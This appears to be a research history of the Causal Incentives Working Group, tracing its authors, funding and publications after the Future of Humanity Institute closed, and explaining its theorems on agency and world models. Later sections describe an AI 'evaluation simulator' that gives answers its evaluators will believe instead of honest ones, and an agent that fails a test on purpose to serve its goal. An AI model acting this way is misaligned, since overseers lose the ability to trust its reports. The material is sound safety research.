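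In 2021, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) published a news item announcing the working group on causal incentives and its first four papers. But the key publications listed on FHI's closing page include eight papers under AI safety, none of them about causal incentives. The list does include *Safely Interruptible Agents*, the 2016 joint paper with DeepMind.

These omissions do not prove that FHI mattered little to the theory. Sandberg's report is a personal account, and he mainly researched other topics, such as brain emulation and the distant future. FHI also let people create subgroups with wide autonomy, so the safety team could have done a lot of work that the rest of the institute rarely saw.

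Sandberg describes FHI's usual method as finding a neglected subject, showing that progress was possible and letting the subject go once others had taken it up. Research on AI governance followed this pattern when its team left Oxford. Causal incentive analysis fits only partly, because DeepMind researchers worked on it from the start and FHI did not need to find another institution to continue it.

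### Carey's move away from FHI

Carey trained as a doctor in Australia and took a master's degree in bioinformatics in London before becoming an FHI intern in 2016. After short periods at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and OpenAI, he returned to FHI as a research fellow. For about two years, he held the fellowship while working on a doctorate in statistics at Oxford.

This second place allowed him to stay at Oxford when he left FHI in July 2022. He went straight to DeepMind for an internship that lasted until October. His CV gives no reason for his leaving FHI, and the freeze may or may not have played a part. A University of Oxford profile from the third year of his doctorate describes him as a collaborator of the working group who had previously worked at FHI and DeepMind. He also taught courses in probability and statistical programming.

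*Human Control* and the long paper on causal games came out in 2023, after Carey had left FHI. He finished his thesis in June 2024, two months after FHI closed.

FHI had run its own scholarships for Oxford doctoral students since 2018, but Carey's acknowledgements list only Open Philanthropy as a funder. If Open Philanthropy paid for the doctorate directly, as the wording suggests, FHI's closure could not have ended that funding.

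Carey has since moved away from university research. He worked as a quantitative researcher at the trading firm Optiver, and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, now lists him as a research manager. It says he previously worked on causal models and is still interested in AI safety theory.

### The other authors

Carey and colleagues prepared a slide for a conference tutorial on 31 July 2023 that showed the working group's 13 members, none of them listed under FHI. Five were at Oxford, two at DeepMind, two at Imperial College London, and one each at King's College London, University College London, New York University and the University of Barcelona.

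The slide makes the group look more separate from FHI than it was. FHI was part of Oxford, and the slide lists Hammond only as "Oxford", although he still had a desk at the institute. The slide does show that, nine months before the closure, the group could describe itself without mentioning FHI.

On 7 May 2024, three weeks after the closure, Everitt showed an updated slide in a talk on *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), which examines what agents must learn in order to adapt. The slide again listed 13 people. Two had gone, one from Oxford and one from University College London, and two had joined, one from Chalmers University in Sweden and one from Chicago. Carey, Fox and Hammond were still listed under Oxford. The slide also had an extra space marked "You", as an invitation for others to take part.

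The table below lists the posts of eleven of the main authors. A date in brackets is the date of the paper or slide that gives the post.

| Author | Post in 2021 | Post in April 2024 | Latest known post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan Carey | FHI research fellow and Oxford doctoral student | Oxford doctoral student | Research manager at MATS |
| Tom Everitt | DeepMind | DeepMind | DeepMind (June 2025) |
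| Sebastian Farquhar | Oxford and DeepMind (2022) | Unclear | DeepMind (2025) |
| Chris van Merwijk | Unclear | Unclear | Carnegie Mellon University (June 2025) |
| Carolyn Ashurst | Alan Turing Institute (2022) | Unclear | Alan Turing Institute (2022) |
| Lewis Hammond | Oxford and FHI | Oxford and FHI, until it closed | Cooperative AI Foundation (2026) |
| James Fox | Oxford | Oxford | Oxford (May 2024) |
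| Eric Langlois | DeepMind, University of Toronto and Vector Institute | Unclear | University of Toronto (June 2025) |
| Francis Ward | Unclear | Imperial College London | Independent researcher (June 2026) |
| Matt MacDermott | Unclear | Imperial College London | Imperial College London (May 2024) |
| Jonathan Richens | Unclear | DeepMind | DeepMind (February 2026) |

The positions given here for van Merwijk and Langlois may be out of date. They come from the June 2025 version of *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, which Carey and Everitt wrote with three colleagues. Work on that paper had begun years earlier, and authors sometimes keep the affiliation they had when they did the research. The same version lists Carey at Oxford, a year after he finished his thesis.

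FHI also had links with the group that the table doesn't show. In 2017, Farquhar was first author of a report on diplomacy and existential risk for the Global Priorities Project, a collaboration between FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism. FHI's closing page lists a 2021 paper Ashurst co-wrote, on requiring AI researchers to consider the wider effects of their work, among its key papers on AI governance. FHI thus had links with at least four of the eleven, but only Hammond is known to have still been there in April 2024.

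Hammond's doctorate had public funding, so his research did not depend on FHI alone. FHI gave him a desk and colleagues, but it is unclear whether it also paid him. He lost the desk in 2024 but kept working on causal games.

The university authors have moved around more than those at DeepMind. This probably has more to do with the length of a doctorate than with the closure, because people at Imperial moved on too. Ward was working independently by 2026. MacDermott and Damiano Fornasiere, the group's member in Barcelona, co-wrote a 2025 paper on the dangers of superintelligent agents, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Armstrong, whose ideas the group often analysed with its theory, also left Oxford, and by November 2024 was chief mathematician of a start-up he had co-founded to build safe AI.

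### Funding after FHI

DeepMind employed Everitt and Richens, Open Philanthropy funded Carey's doctorate, and public grants supported Hammond and Fox. FHI's clearest direct contribution was Carey's salary, which ended in July 2022, so the institute's closure removed little of the money still supporting the theory.

Open Philanthropy continued to fund AI research at Oxford. Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* (2025) records a grant of £4.25 million over four years, about a third the size of the largest grant FHI received. The new grant pays for students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting academics to do technical work that could help governments and others oversee AI. The initiative is part of the Oxford Martin School, which provided FHI's first funding in 2005.

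The grant fits Oxford's prediction that researchers elsewhere in the university would continue work in the field. It also suggests that the university was still willing to accept Open Philanthropy's money for AI research outside the Faculty of Philosophy. But the grant's stated purpose is AI governance, and none of it is set aside for causal incentive analysis.

### Everitt and Richens at DeepMind

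Carey no longer does this research full-time, so the theory depends more on Everitt and Richens. Both were probably still at DeepMind in 2026, although Everitt's latest clear affiliation with the company is in his June 2025 paper with Carey. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, a preprint by Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues about robots that use language models to plan, is dated 12 February 2026. It lists Richens as a DeepMind researcher, along with Orseau, ten years after Orseau's paper with Armstrong.

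*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., June 2026) uses causal influence diagrams to study whether training can make an AI system report its beliefs honestly. Everitt and Richens co-wrote it, but no affiliation clearly appears beside either name. This is weak evidence that they had left DeepMind, since Richens had been listed there only four months earlier. Korbinian Friedl was at the London School of Economics, and Ward and Paul Rapoport were working independently. More than two years after FHI closed, Everitt and Richens were still writing about causal influence diagrams with people outside DeepMind, but none of their co-authors on this paper was at Oxford.

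## Agency, goals and world models, from 2022

Anyone who draws a causal influence diagram has to identify which parts of a system are decisions and which are utilities. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues proposed a way to do this by experiment. They released the paper in August 2022, and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published it the following year. Two of them, Tom Everitt and Jonathan Richens, then studied what an agent must know about the world to act well in it, and later whether training can make an agent report what it knows.

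### Agents as systems that adapt

Kenton and colleagues define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to them. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

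Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on how much of its history one includes. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will carry on as before, so it is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Most reinforcement learning works the same way, since the training process adapts to a new environment but the finished policy doesn't. Language models are harder to classify because their weights are also fixed after training, but they can act on a description of new rules.

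An earlier definition, by Laurent Orseau and two colleagues in 2018, relied on compression. If assuming that a system pursues some objective makes its behaviour much shorter to describe, the system is probably an agent. Kenton and colleagues object that this does not work for a system that makes a single yes-or-no decision, because the description of its behaviour cannot get any shorter. The definition may also count the rock as an agent, because it is based only on what a system does and not on what it would do if things were different.

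### Finding the decisions and the utilities

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time and otherwise slides the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse goes right, its chance of finding the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

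The experimenter changes the ice or the cheese, lets the mouse get used to the change, and sees whether it behaves differently:

| Mouse ends up where it meant to go | Cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it goes right | Chance if it goes left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of the time | 90% of the time | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |
| 75% of the time | 10% of the time | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
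| 25% of the time | 90% of the time | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |

The method uses the mechanism variables from the work on causal games, which represent the rule behind each ordinary variable. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed, and draws an arrow to any mechanism that responds. Here the mouse's policy responds to both the ice and the placement of the cheese, so its mechanism receives two arrows.

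Two further tests distinguish what the mouse wants from what is merely useful to it:

- **Does the response survive if the variable no longer affects anything else?** If the mouse's position had no effect on whether it found the cheese, it would stop caring about the ice. Position is therefore only a means to an end. Finding the cheese has no further effects in the model, so the mouse's response to the cheese passes this test.
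- **Does the response disappear if the decision no longer affects anything?** If going left or right made no difference to where the mouse ended up, it would have no reason to respond to the cheese. It therefore responds for the sake of its decision's effects.

An arrow that passes both tests runs from the mechanism of a utility to the mechanism of a decision. Decisions and utilities connected by these arrows belong to the same agent. If no arrow passes both tests, the system contains no agents.

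Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the correct diagram under several assumptions. Every agent must choose its best policy after each change and break ties between equally good policies consistently. The experimenter must be able to impose any rule on any variable and make the agents aware of it. Testing real animals or software this way could require a great many trials.

The proof also excludes some important cases. If a person and a robot share a utility, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the procedure treats them as one agent. It can also miss an agent whose only influence on its own utility is through another agent's reaction to its policy. The result depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the true utility is missing from the model, the procedure labels the direct causes of that utility as utilities.

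### Doubts about the earlier diagrams

The method exposed a weakness in the theory of incentives. The redesigned recommender in *Agent Incentives*, for example, is rewarded for predicted clicks, but Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually train a click predictor on data from past users. If people began to react differently to what they saw, the retrained predictor would change, and so would the recommender's policy. The recommender would then be adapting to how its posts influence people, which is goal-directed influence under this definition.

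The original diagram shows no such incentive, and it looks the same whether the developers trained the predictor on past users or found a way to avoid the problem. Kenton and colleagues conclude that analysts can rely on a diagram to show which incentives exist only if no mechanism other than the agents' policies depends on another mechanism. They name six papers, four of which Everitt co-wrote, whose applications of the method this puts in doubt.

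The same dependence is a problem for many methods that learn causal graphs from data, because they assume that mechanisms are independent of one another. That assumption is reasonable for the effect of altitude on temperature, which is the same in every country, but not for a shop's pricing, which changes when its customers' habits do. Data about societies, or from reinforcement-learning agents that are still training, will often violate it.

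### What a robust agent must know

An agent that adapts when the world changes must have some information about how the world works. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem showing that some optimal controller chooses its action as a fixed function of the system's state. A controller that always does the same thing meets that condition, so the theorem does not prove that every good controller must have such information, although it is often taken to.

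Richens and Everitt proved a stronger result in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They consider an agent that makes one decision and is told how its environment has changed. The changes are local interventions, which set, shift or flip the value of a variable without reference to the others. They also include mixtures, in which one intervention happens with some probability and another happens otherwise. The proof relies on two main assumptions:

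- The decision does not affect any variable that in turn affects utility. A program that diagnoses patients meets this condition if its diagnosis has no effect on their health. A robot that moves objects does not.
- The best policy depends on the probabilities in the environment. If the same decision were always best, the agent would need to know nothing.

Suppose an observer knows the agent's utility function and can see its optimal policy after every such change. For almost all environments, the observer can then work out the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect utility, directly or indirectly, including those the agent never observes.

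The umbrella example shows how the proof works. At the earlier costs of 1 for carrying the umbrella and 10 for getting wet, a person with no forecast should take it whenever the chance of rain is above 10%. An observer who wants to know how low air pressure affects rain offers a mixture. With probability q, someone lowers the pressure and the weather takes its course. Otherwise, someone makes sure that it stays dry. If r is the chance of rain under low pressure, the overall chance of rain is q × r. The person is indifferent when

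q × r = 0.1

If the person starts taking the umbrella at q = 0.2, then r must be 0.5. The observer repeats the experiment with high pressure. If the person now switches at q = 0.5, the chance of rain under high pressure is 0.2. The two answers differ, so pressure affects rain. If someone had moved a barometer's needle instead, a well-informed person would have switched at the same point each time, because the needle does not cause rain.

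The same reasoning works if the agent is slightly worse than optimal. For a small loss of utility, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the loss, and the observer may miss some weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can find a nearly optimal policy after any of these changes. They tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables and recovered the causal structure from the agents' choices.

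The words "almost all" exclude environments in which exact parameter values make a cause undetectable from the agent's choices. For example, if a variable changes the spread of an outcome but not its average, and only the average matters to the agent, the agent's choices will not reveal that variable.

The theorem also limits what training can achieve. Suppose a program learns to diagnose a disease from a symptom. It can learn from its data that the two occur together, but generally not which causes the other. A doctor who moves to a ward where every patient takes painkillers knows that a patient without the symptom may still have the disease. The program can adapt as reliably only if it can infer the direction of cause and effect from its training data or some further assumption. So although training on many environments rewards an agent for learning a causal model, it does not guarantee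 that the agent can learn one.

The agent has "learned a causal model" only in the quite weak sense that its policies contain all the information in the model. A huge table listing the best decision after every possible change would qualify, although nothing in it resembles reasoning about causes. The agent also has to cope with changes to every variable in the environment, and Carey doubts that real systems are so general. Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with fewer changes to have learned part of the causal model.

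They thought it would be possible to drop the first assumption, which excludes most robots and game-playing programs. Friedl and colleagues credit Matteo Ceriscioli and Karthika Mohan with partly extending the theorem to such cases in 2025.

### World models from goals

In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model, because the world is its own best model. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and two colleagues, all at DeepMind, set out to test this idea for agents that pursue many goals in a single environment whose rules stay fixed. Unlike in the 2024 theorem, the agent's actions change the state of the world.

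The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. It can get from any state to any other. Its goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as "go to the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between such sequences. An agent is competent up to depth n if, for every goal with at most n sub-goals, it succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent. A world model gives the probability p that a particular action in one state leads to another state. The main theorem shows that an observer can estimate each p from the agent's policy with

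error ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

To estimate p, the observer gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose a robot can try a stiff door 100 times. One goal is for the door to open at most r times, and the other is for it to open more than r times. If the door opens 30% of the time, a good agent will choose "more than r" for low values of r and switch to "at most r" when r reaches 30. The observer can therefore infer the probability from the switching point, even if the robot has no number for it in its code. A less competent agent may switch too early or too late, which is why the error depends on δ.

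Some values of the formula show how much an agent has to know:

| True probability p | Number of sub-goals n | Success compared with the best agent | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 90% | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 501 | 90% | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 501 | 50% | 0.045 |
| 0.001 | 501 | 90% | 0.002 |

An agent that can handle very long goals must have an accurate model, even if it often fails. But in the last row the possible error is twice the probability itself, so the agent's model may contain no information about an event that happens once in a thousand attempts. Rare events like this may matter most for safety.

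Agents that optimize only for the next step are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal even if nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its policy. The agent only has to identify the action most likely to work, not estimate how likely it is to work.

They also tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

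General agents do not do equally well at everything, which is still a serious problem for applying the theorem. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) therefore certifies an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, requiring a high success rate only on short goals that involve that transition. This is closer to how one would test a real system, though it yields reliable knowledge of some transitions instead of a complete model. The original proof did not need competence at every goal either, since n well-chosen goals are enough for each estimate.

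The two theorems concern different kinds of knowledge. Suppose two things change at the same moment and one causes the other. An agent needs only to predict how both will change in order to pursue new goals, but to cope with interventions it must also know which is the cause. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

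These results do not establish what an agent must know when it cannot see the whole state of the world, as is usual outside games and simulations. They also do not show that an agent uses the model to plan. The method can also underestimate an agent's knowledge, because an agent with an excellent model may still plan badly.

One trained network seems to use an internal model. Richens and Everitt describe an experiment in which other researchers trained a small language model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network developed an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered it, the predicted moves changed to match, even for positions unlike any in the training data.

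### The limits of predicting an agent from its behaviour

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show that even if an agent's policy contains a world model, watching the agent for a long time is not always enough to predict what it will do elsewhere. They assume that a world model guides the agent's behaviour, and derive bounds on what the agent might do in an environment where nobody has yet observed it. These bounds are a theoretical limit on prediction from behaviour alone.

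The barometer example shows why there must be such a limit. Suppose someone always takes an umbrella when the needle is low. They may understand that the needle only indicates the pressure, or they may believe that it brings the rain. Both beliefs lead to the same behaviour as long as nobody touches the barometer. But if someone else pushes the needle down on a fine day and says so, a person with the first belief leaves the umbrella at home, while a person with the second takes it. An observer who has seen only ordinary days cannot know which will happen.

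This is consistent with the two theorems on world models, because they assume that the observer can see how the agent responds to a large set of interventions or goals and knows that it responds well. Here, the observer has to predict the agent's response to a change that neither of them has encountered. A safety test before release is usually closer to this second situation.

Bellot and colleagues also allow for some uncertainty about the agent's goal. But according to Friedl and colleagues, this allowance covers only goals that remain statistically correlated with the intended one after the environment changes. An agent whose real goal had no such correlation could therefore behave in ways that the bounds do not cover.

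### Measuring goal-directedness

A yes-or-no definition of agency does not show how strongly a system pursues a goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews two measures that Everitt helped to develop.

Matt MacDermott, James Fox, Francesco Belardinelli and Everitt proposed the first in 2024. It follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system has goals to the extent that assuming it has them helps predict its behaviour. The measure depends on how well a proposed utility function predicts what the system does. If assuming that the mouse wants cheese predicts its moves much better than guessing, the mouse is strongly directed towards cheese. If it wanders at random, no utility function helps predict its moves, so the measure is low.

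Everitt and other colleagues applied the second measure to language models in 2025. This measure takes account of a model's capabilities. For example, if two models each complete 60% of a task, one that could do no more is using its skills fully, while one that could have completed 90% is less goal-directed. The researchers found that goal-directedness in language models was measurably different from performance and carried over from one task to another.

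Arghal and colleagues see two weaknesses in behavioural measures. A system may fail because it lacks a skill rather than the goal, the problem the 2025 measure tries to solve. A system with the wrong goal may also behave well, or fail a test on purpose, because doing so serves its goal. They also cite critics who argue that behavioural measures work poorly when goals are vague, when the agent is uncertain, or when several agents interact.

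In their own study, they therefore examined the model's internals as well as its behaviour. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to find its way through grids of 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, ranging from no inner walls to a full maze. They gave it the whole grid as text and compared each move with the best possible one. The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference, so the model seems to respond to the task rather than to how the grid looks.

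They then added a key, which in some grids opened a door on the way to the goal and in others had no use:

| Grid | Reached the goal | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| Key needed to open a door | 100% | 100% |
| Key present but no door | 98.9% | 17.0% |
| Two equally short routes, useless key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| The same two routes, no key | 75.5% | Does not apply |

The model could pursue a key as a step towards something else, but it also moved towards keys that were useless. In the grids with a key and no door, 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. The gap between 71.4% and 75.5% may be due to chance, because there were at most about 100 trials of each kind.

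Arghal and colleagues investigated what the model represented by training probes, which are small programs designed to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and some of its planned moves. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map, even where the map was inaccurate. After the model reasoned in writing, its activity contained less information about the layout of the grid and more about the next move.

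Behaviour alone cannot show whether a mistake comes from a wrong map or from a different goal. But as Richens and colleagues had pointed out the year before, researchers train a probe on examples with known answers, so it can be unclear whether the knowledge is in the network, in the probe or in the two together. The study also covers only one fairly small model on simple grids. Arghal and colleagues avoided grids that the model could see only in part, because language models did so badly on them that it was hard to tell a lack of skill from a lack of purpose.

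### Asking an agent what it knows

If a capable agent knows how the world works, the simplest way to use that knowledge would be to ask the agent questions. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl and colleagues study whether training can make the agent answer honestly. Paul Christiano and two colleagues had described the problem informally in 2021.

The main example is an AI weather reporter that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions about the weather. Its developers see the same measurements, so they can check its answers about them. But they also want to know whether the sun was shining, which nobody measured. Sunshine affects the measurements, so the AI may be able to infer it, perhaps better than the developers can. In the diagram, no arrow runs from sunshine to the reward, because the developers cannot base the reward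 on something they don't observe.

An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the agent's own model of the world. A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time will sometimes make an honest mistake. A referee who ignores the linesmen's accurate reports because he wrongly believes they have taken bribes will sometimes make one too.

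Friedl and colleagues use the 2024 theorem on causal models to prove that honest and truthful answers become the same for a capable agent with enough information. As the agent becomes more capable, its model approaches the truth, and if its observations are enough to settle the question, its best guess is eventually always correct. Developers who could always recognise the truth could therefore encourage honesty by rewarding correct answers.

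In practice, developers have to reward the answers they believe are correct. Instead of answering honestly, an agent can therefore predict what the evaluator will believe and say that. Friedl and colleagues call an agent that does this an evaluation simulator.

Suppose that the developers judge sunshine by temperature alone, and that during training every hot day is dry and sunny and every cold day is wet and dull. Then a hot, wet day arrives, with no sun:

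| | Hot and dry | Cold and wet | Hot and wet, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the sun shining? | Yes | No | No |
| Developers' judgement | Yes | No | Yes |
| Honest agent's answer | Yes | No | No |
| Evaluation simulator's answer | Yes | No | Yes |

By assumption, the developers made no mistakes during training, so the two agents gave the same answers and earned the same reward. The training data therefore favours neither agent, and more examples of the same kind would not help, because the agents differ only where the developers are wrong.

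The theorem generalises this example. Suppose the evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong in some other situation. If the training method can produce any agent that performs optimally in training, it may produce an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally is dishonest. Random mistakes may do less harm because the agent cannot predict them.

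Economists have designed auctions in which bidders do best by revealing what an object is worth to them. These auctions work because the winner receives the object and pays for it. Someone who questions an AI system after training usually offers no reward for an honest answer, so the system will be honest only if it learned honesty in training and still applies it.

The impossibility theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but does not show that dishonest agents are likely. Training methods may in practice favour one kind of agent, for instance because it is simpler, but the theorem does not establish which kind. It also does not cover methods that examine an agent's internal workings, which Friedl and colleagues suggest as a way forward. They also assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables. Without that assumption, it might be hard even to define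 an honest answer.

Probes like those in the grid study are one way to look inside an agent, but they could run into the same difficulty. Researchers know where the goal is in a grid, so they can check a probe's output. For a fact that nobody can observe, they would have to train the probe on easier cases, where what the agent believes and what it expects people to believe could be the same. The probe might then learn to detect either.

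The developers also cannot rely on the 2024 method to extract the agent's world model, because it requires knowing the agent's utility function. Applying it to the weather reporter would mean assuming that each answer is an attempt to be right about the sun. If the agent were instead predicting how the developers would evaluate its answers, the method would recover an accurate model of their judgements, mislabelled as a model of the sunshine.

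## Joint authorship tested against the publication record

Many papers on causal incentives had authors at both DeepMind and Oxford, and the research continued after the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed. Joint authorship may not explain why it continued. It does so only if the research would probably have stopped, or shrunk much more, had the same people worked separately.

Joint authorship could have protected the research in four ways:

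- An author on a company salary can carry on when a co-author's university post ends.
- An unfinished paper has a second author who can finish it.
- A student whose institute closes still has a senior collaborator elsewhere.
- Journals and free software make the results available to people outside the group.

### The affiliation count

In April 2025, the Causal Incentives Working Group's publication list had 20 papers from 2019 to 2024, each co-written by at least one of Tom Everitt, Jonathan Richens and Lewis Hammond. The table below adds seven papers and runs to December 2026. Each added paper had to have at least one of those three, Ryan Carey or Sebastian Farquhar as an author, and had to use causal influence diagrams or causal games, or develop the theorems on world models. The seven are Carey, Lee and Evans's paper on insoluble problems, the 2024 measure of goal-directedness, MONA,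 the 2025 papers on general agents and on predicting agents, and the 2026 papers on latent knowledge and collective agency.

This section dates each paper by when a conference or journal accepted it, or by when it first came out if it was only a preprint. Two papers presented in May 2024 therefore fall before the closure. A paper with authors from DeepMind, Oxford and a third institution goes in the DeepMind and Oxford column. If a paper's affiliations are missing or unclear, the count uses the posts its authors are known to have held.

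| Period | Papers | DeepMind and Oxford | DeepMind and another university | DeepMind without a university | University without DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to June 2022 | 11 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| July 2022 to 16 April 2024 | 9 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| After the closure, to December 2026 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Nine of the first eleven papers had authors from both DeepMind and a university. The proportion fell to six of nine after Carey left FHI in July 2022, and to two of seven after FHI closed. Papers with both DeepMind and Oxford authors became rare in the middle period, well before the closure.

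Output rose from about 3.3 papers a year to 5 after Carey left, then dropped to about 2.7 after April 2024. Some of that drop may come from how the list was extended, since the group chose the first 20 papers itself and may have applied a looser standard than the one used for the additions.

The numbers are small, so reclassifying a single paper can change a result noticeably. There are several doubtful cases:

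- The reward tampering paper counts as joint only because Everitt and Marcus Hutter gave a second affiliation at the Australian National University. Nobody on it worked solely at a university.
- The count treats the 2026 paper by Friedl and colleagues as joint, despite its missing affiliations, because an online profile of Richens, still up in May 2026, places him on DeepMind's alignment team. If both had left, DeepMind would appear on four of the last seven papers instead of five.
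- The extension leaves out two recent papers with DeepMind authors that make little use of the diagrams, one on goal-directedness in language models and one on robots that plan.
- It also leaves out work on games by other people, such as *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) and *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (2025). The last row may therefore understate how much research continued without DeepMind.

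### Where FHI disappears from the record

FHI is named for only one of the 27 papers, and only on the publisher's web page. That page, for the paper on soluble diagrams, lists van Merwijk and Carey under "FHI, University of Oxford". The published PDF and the preprint give their affiliation only as "University of Oxford". The preprint also lists an email address at the philosophy faculty for van Merwijk and one at Jesus College for Carey.

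Counting by employment gives a very different result. A profile from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence confirms that Carey was an FHI research fellow as well as a doctoral student, and Hammond also belonged to FHI. At least one of them co-wrote each of the seven DeepMind and Oxford papers from the first period. In the middle period, Hammond co-wrote two papers while at FHI. The count for papers after the closure is necessarily zero.

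The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) therefore had a larger part in the early work than the printed affiliations suggest. But its own 2021 announcement overstates that part. Two of the four papers it presented as the working group's results had no Oxford author.

The publisher's page for the paper on fair labels by Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues lists her at both the Alan Turing Institute and Oxford, while the preprint lists only the Turing Institute. This doesn't affect the table, because Carey was at Oxford in either case.

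### Evidence for each kind of protection

The publication record best supports the explanation that Everitt's DeepMind salary kept the research going. Everitt co-wrote 18 of the group's 20 listed papers, including all eight that Carey co-wrote. After Carey's FHI salary ended, Everitt kept publishing with Carey and with a growing number of people elsewhere. But Carey could also have continued without Everitt's salary, because Open Philanthropy was paying for Carey's doctorate.

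The long version of *Agent Incentives* is the one clear example of an unfinished joint project that survived. It was still under review when Carey completed his thesis in June 2024, and a new version came out a year later. His co-authors were Everitt, Eric Langlois, Chris van Merwijk and Shane Legg. Everitt or Legg could have taken over the paper if necessary, but Carey remained its first author, so nobody knows whether they would have.

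Another part of the thesis had no company co-author. Carey and colleagues published their work on insoluble problems in a machine-learning journal in 2024. According to the acknowledgements, Everitt's contribution was to comment on drafts.

Students seem to have relied on their own departments for supervision. Carey had a supervisor in statistics, and Francesco Belardinelli supervised Matt MacDermott at Imperial College London, in a doctoral training centre for safe and trusted AI. Neither would have lost a supervisor when FHI closed. Everitt was their long-term collaborator and knew the theory.

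Shared software did less well. PyCID had authors at Oxford, DeepMind and Toronto, but its updates stopped while several of them were still in research, and shared ownership did not give any of them a reason to maintain it.

The published theorems have been more durable, and people with no apparent connection to the group are now extending them. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), at Carnegie Mellon and Georgia Tech, start from the two results on world models, which concern agents that are told which environment or goal they face. Yamin and colleagues ask what an agent must remember if it has to work out for itself which environment it is in.

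Suppose a delivery robot works in two buildings with identical entrance halls. At the end of the hall it should turn left in one building and right in the other, and the only clues come earlier in its route. To do well in both, the robot must reach the turning with different memories. Yamin and colleagues prove a minimum for how much the two distributions of memories differ, on a scale from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap:

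difference ≥ 1 − η₁ − η₂

For each building, η is the utility the robot loses compared with the best policy, divided by the loss from a wrong turn. The loss from a wrong turn is adjusted for how likely the robot is to reach the turning and how far in the future it lies. If the robot loses 0.1 in each building and the adjusted loss from a wrong turn is 1, the difference must be at least 0.8. They also prove that if the memory is good enough to predict the value of certain test goals, an observer can use it to approximately reconstruct what each action does.

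Richens and Everitt's theorem considers only deterministic policies and requires an agent to stay close to optimal in the worst case. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) allows random choices and requires good performance only on average. Its result still recovers the effects of interventions, but not counterfactuals.

Publication made these extensions possible without joint authorship between Oxford and DeepMind, since Richens and Everitt were both at DeepMind when they proved the theorem. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* is a less clear case of outside use, because Sebastian Benthall, who co-wrote it, had signed a post for the working group with Ward, Everitt and colleagues in *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*.

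### Other explanations

Everitt would probably have continued this work without Oxford. He and his DeepMind colleagues published two of the papers in 2019, before Carey joined, and DeepMind researchers have written three without university co-authors since the closure. Without the collaboration, though, the theory might have been weaker. The 2019 definitions counted incentives that an agent could not act on, and the first paper with Carey replaced them. Farquhar and colleagues used the resulting test for instrumental control incentives when they analysed MONA in 2025.

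Other university groups also account for much of the continuity. Imperial researchers appear on five of the nine papers from the middle period, and Oxford researchers on three. FHI's troubles did not affect Imperial, and Oxford's computer science department had its own staff and public funding. This explanation is compatible with joint authorship, because four of the five Imperial papers also had DeepMind authors, but it means FHI was only one of several possible university partners.

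Grants attached to individuals also made the authors less dependent on an institute. Without doctoral funding, Carey, Hammond and James Fox might have needed FHI salaries, which a co-author at DeepMind could not simply have replaced.

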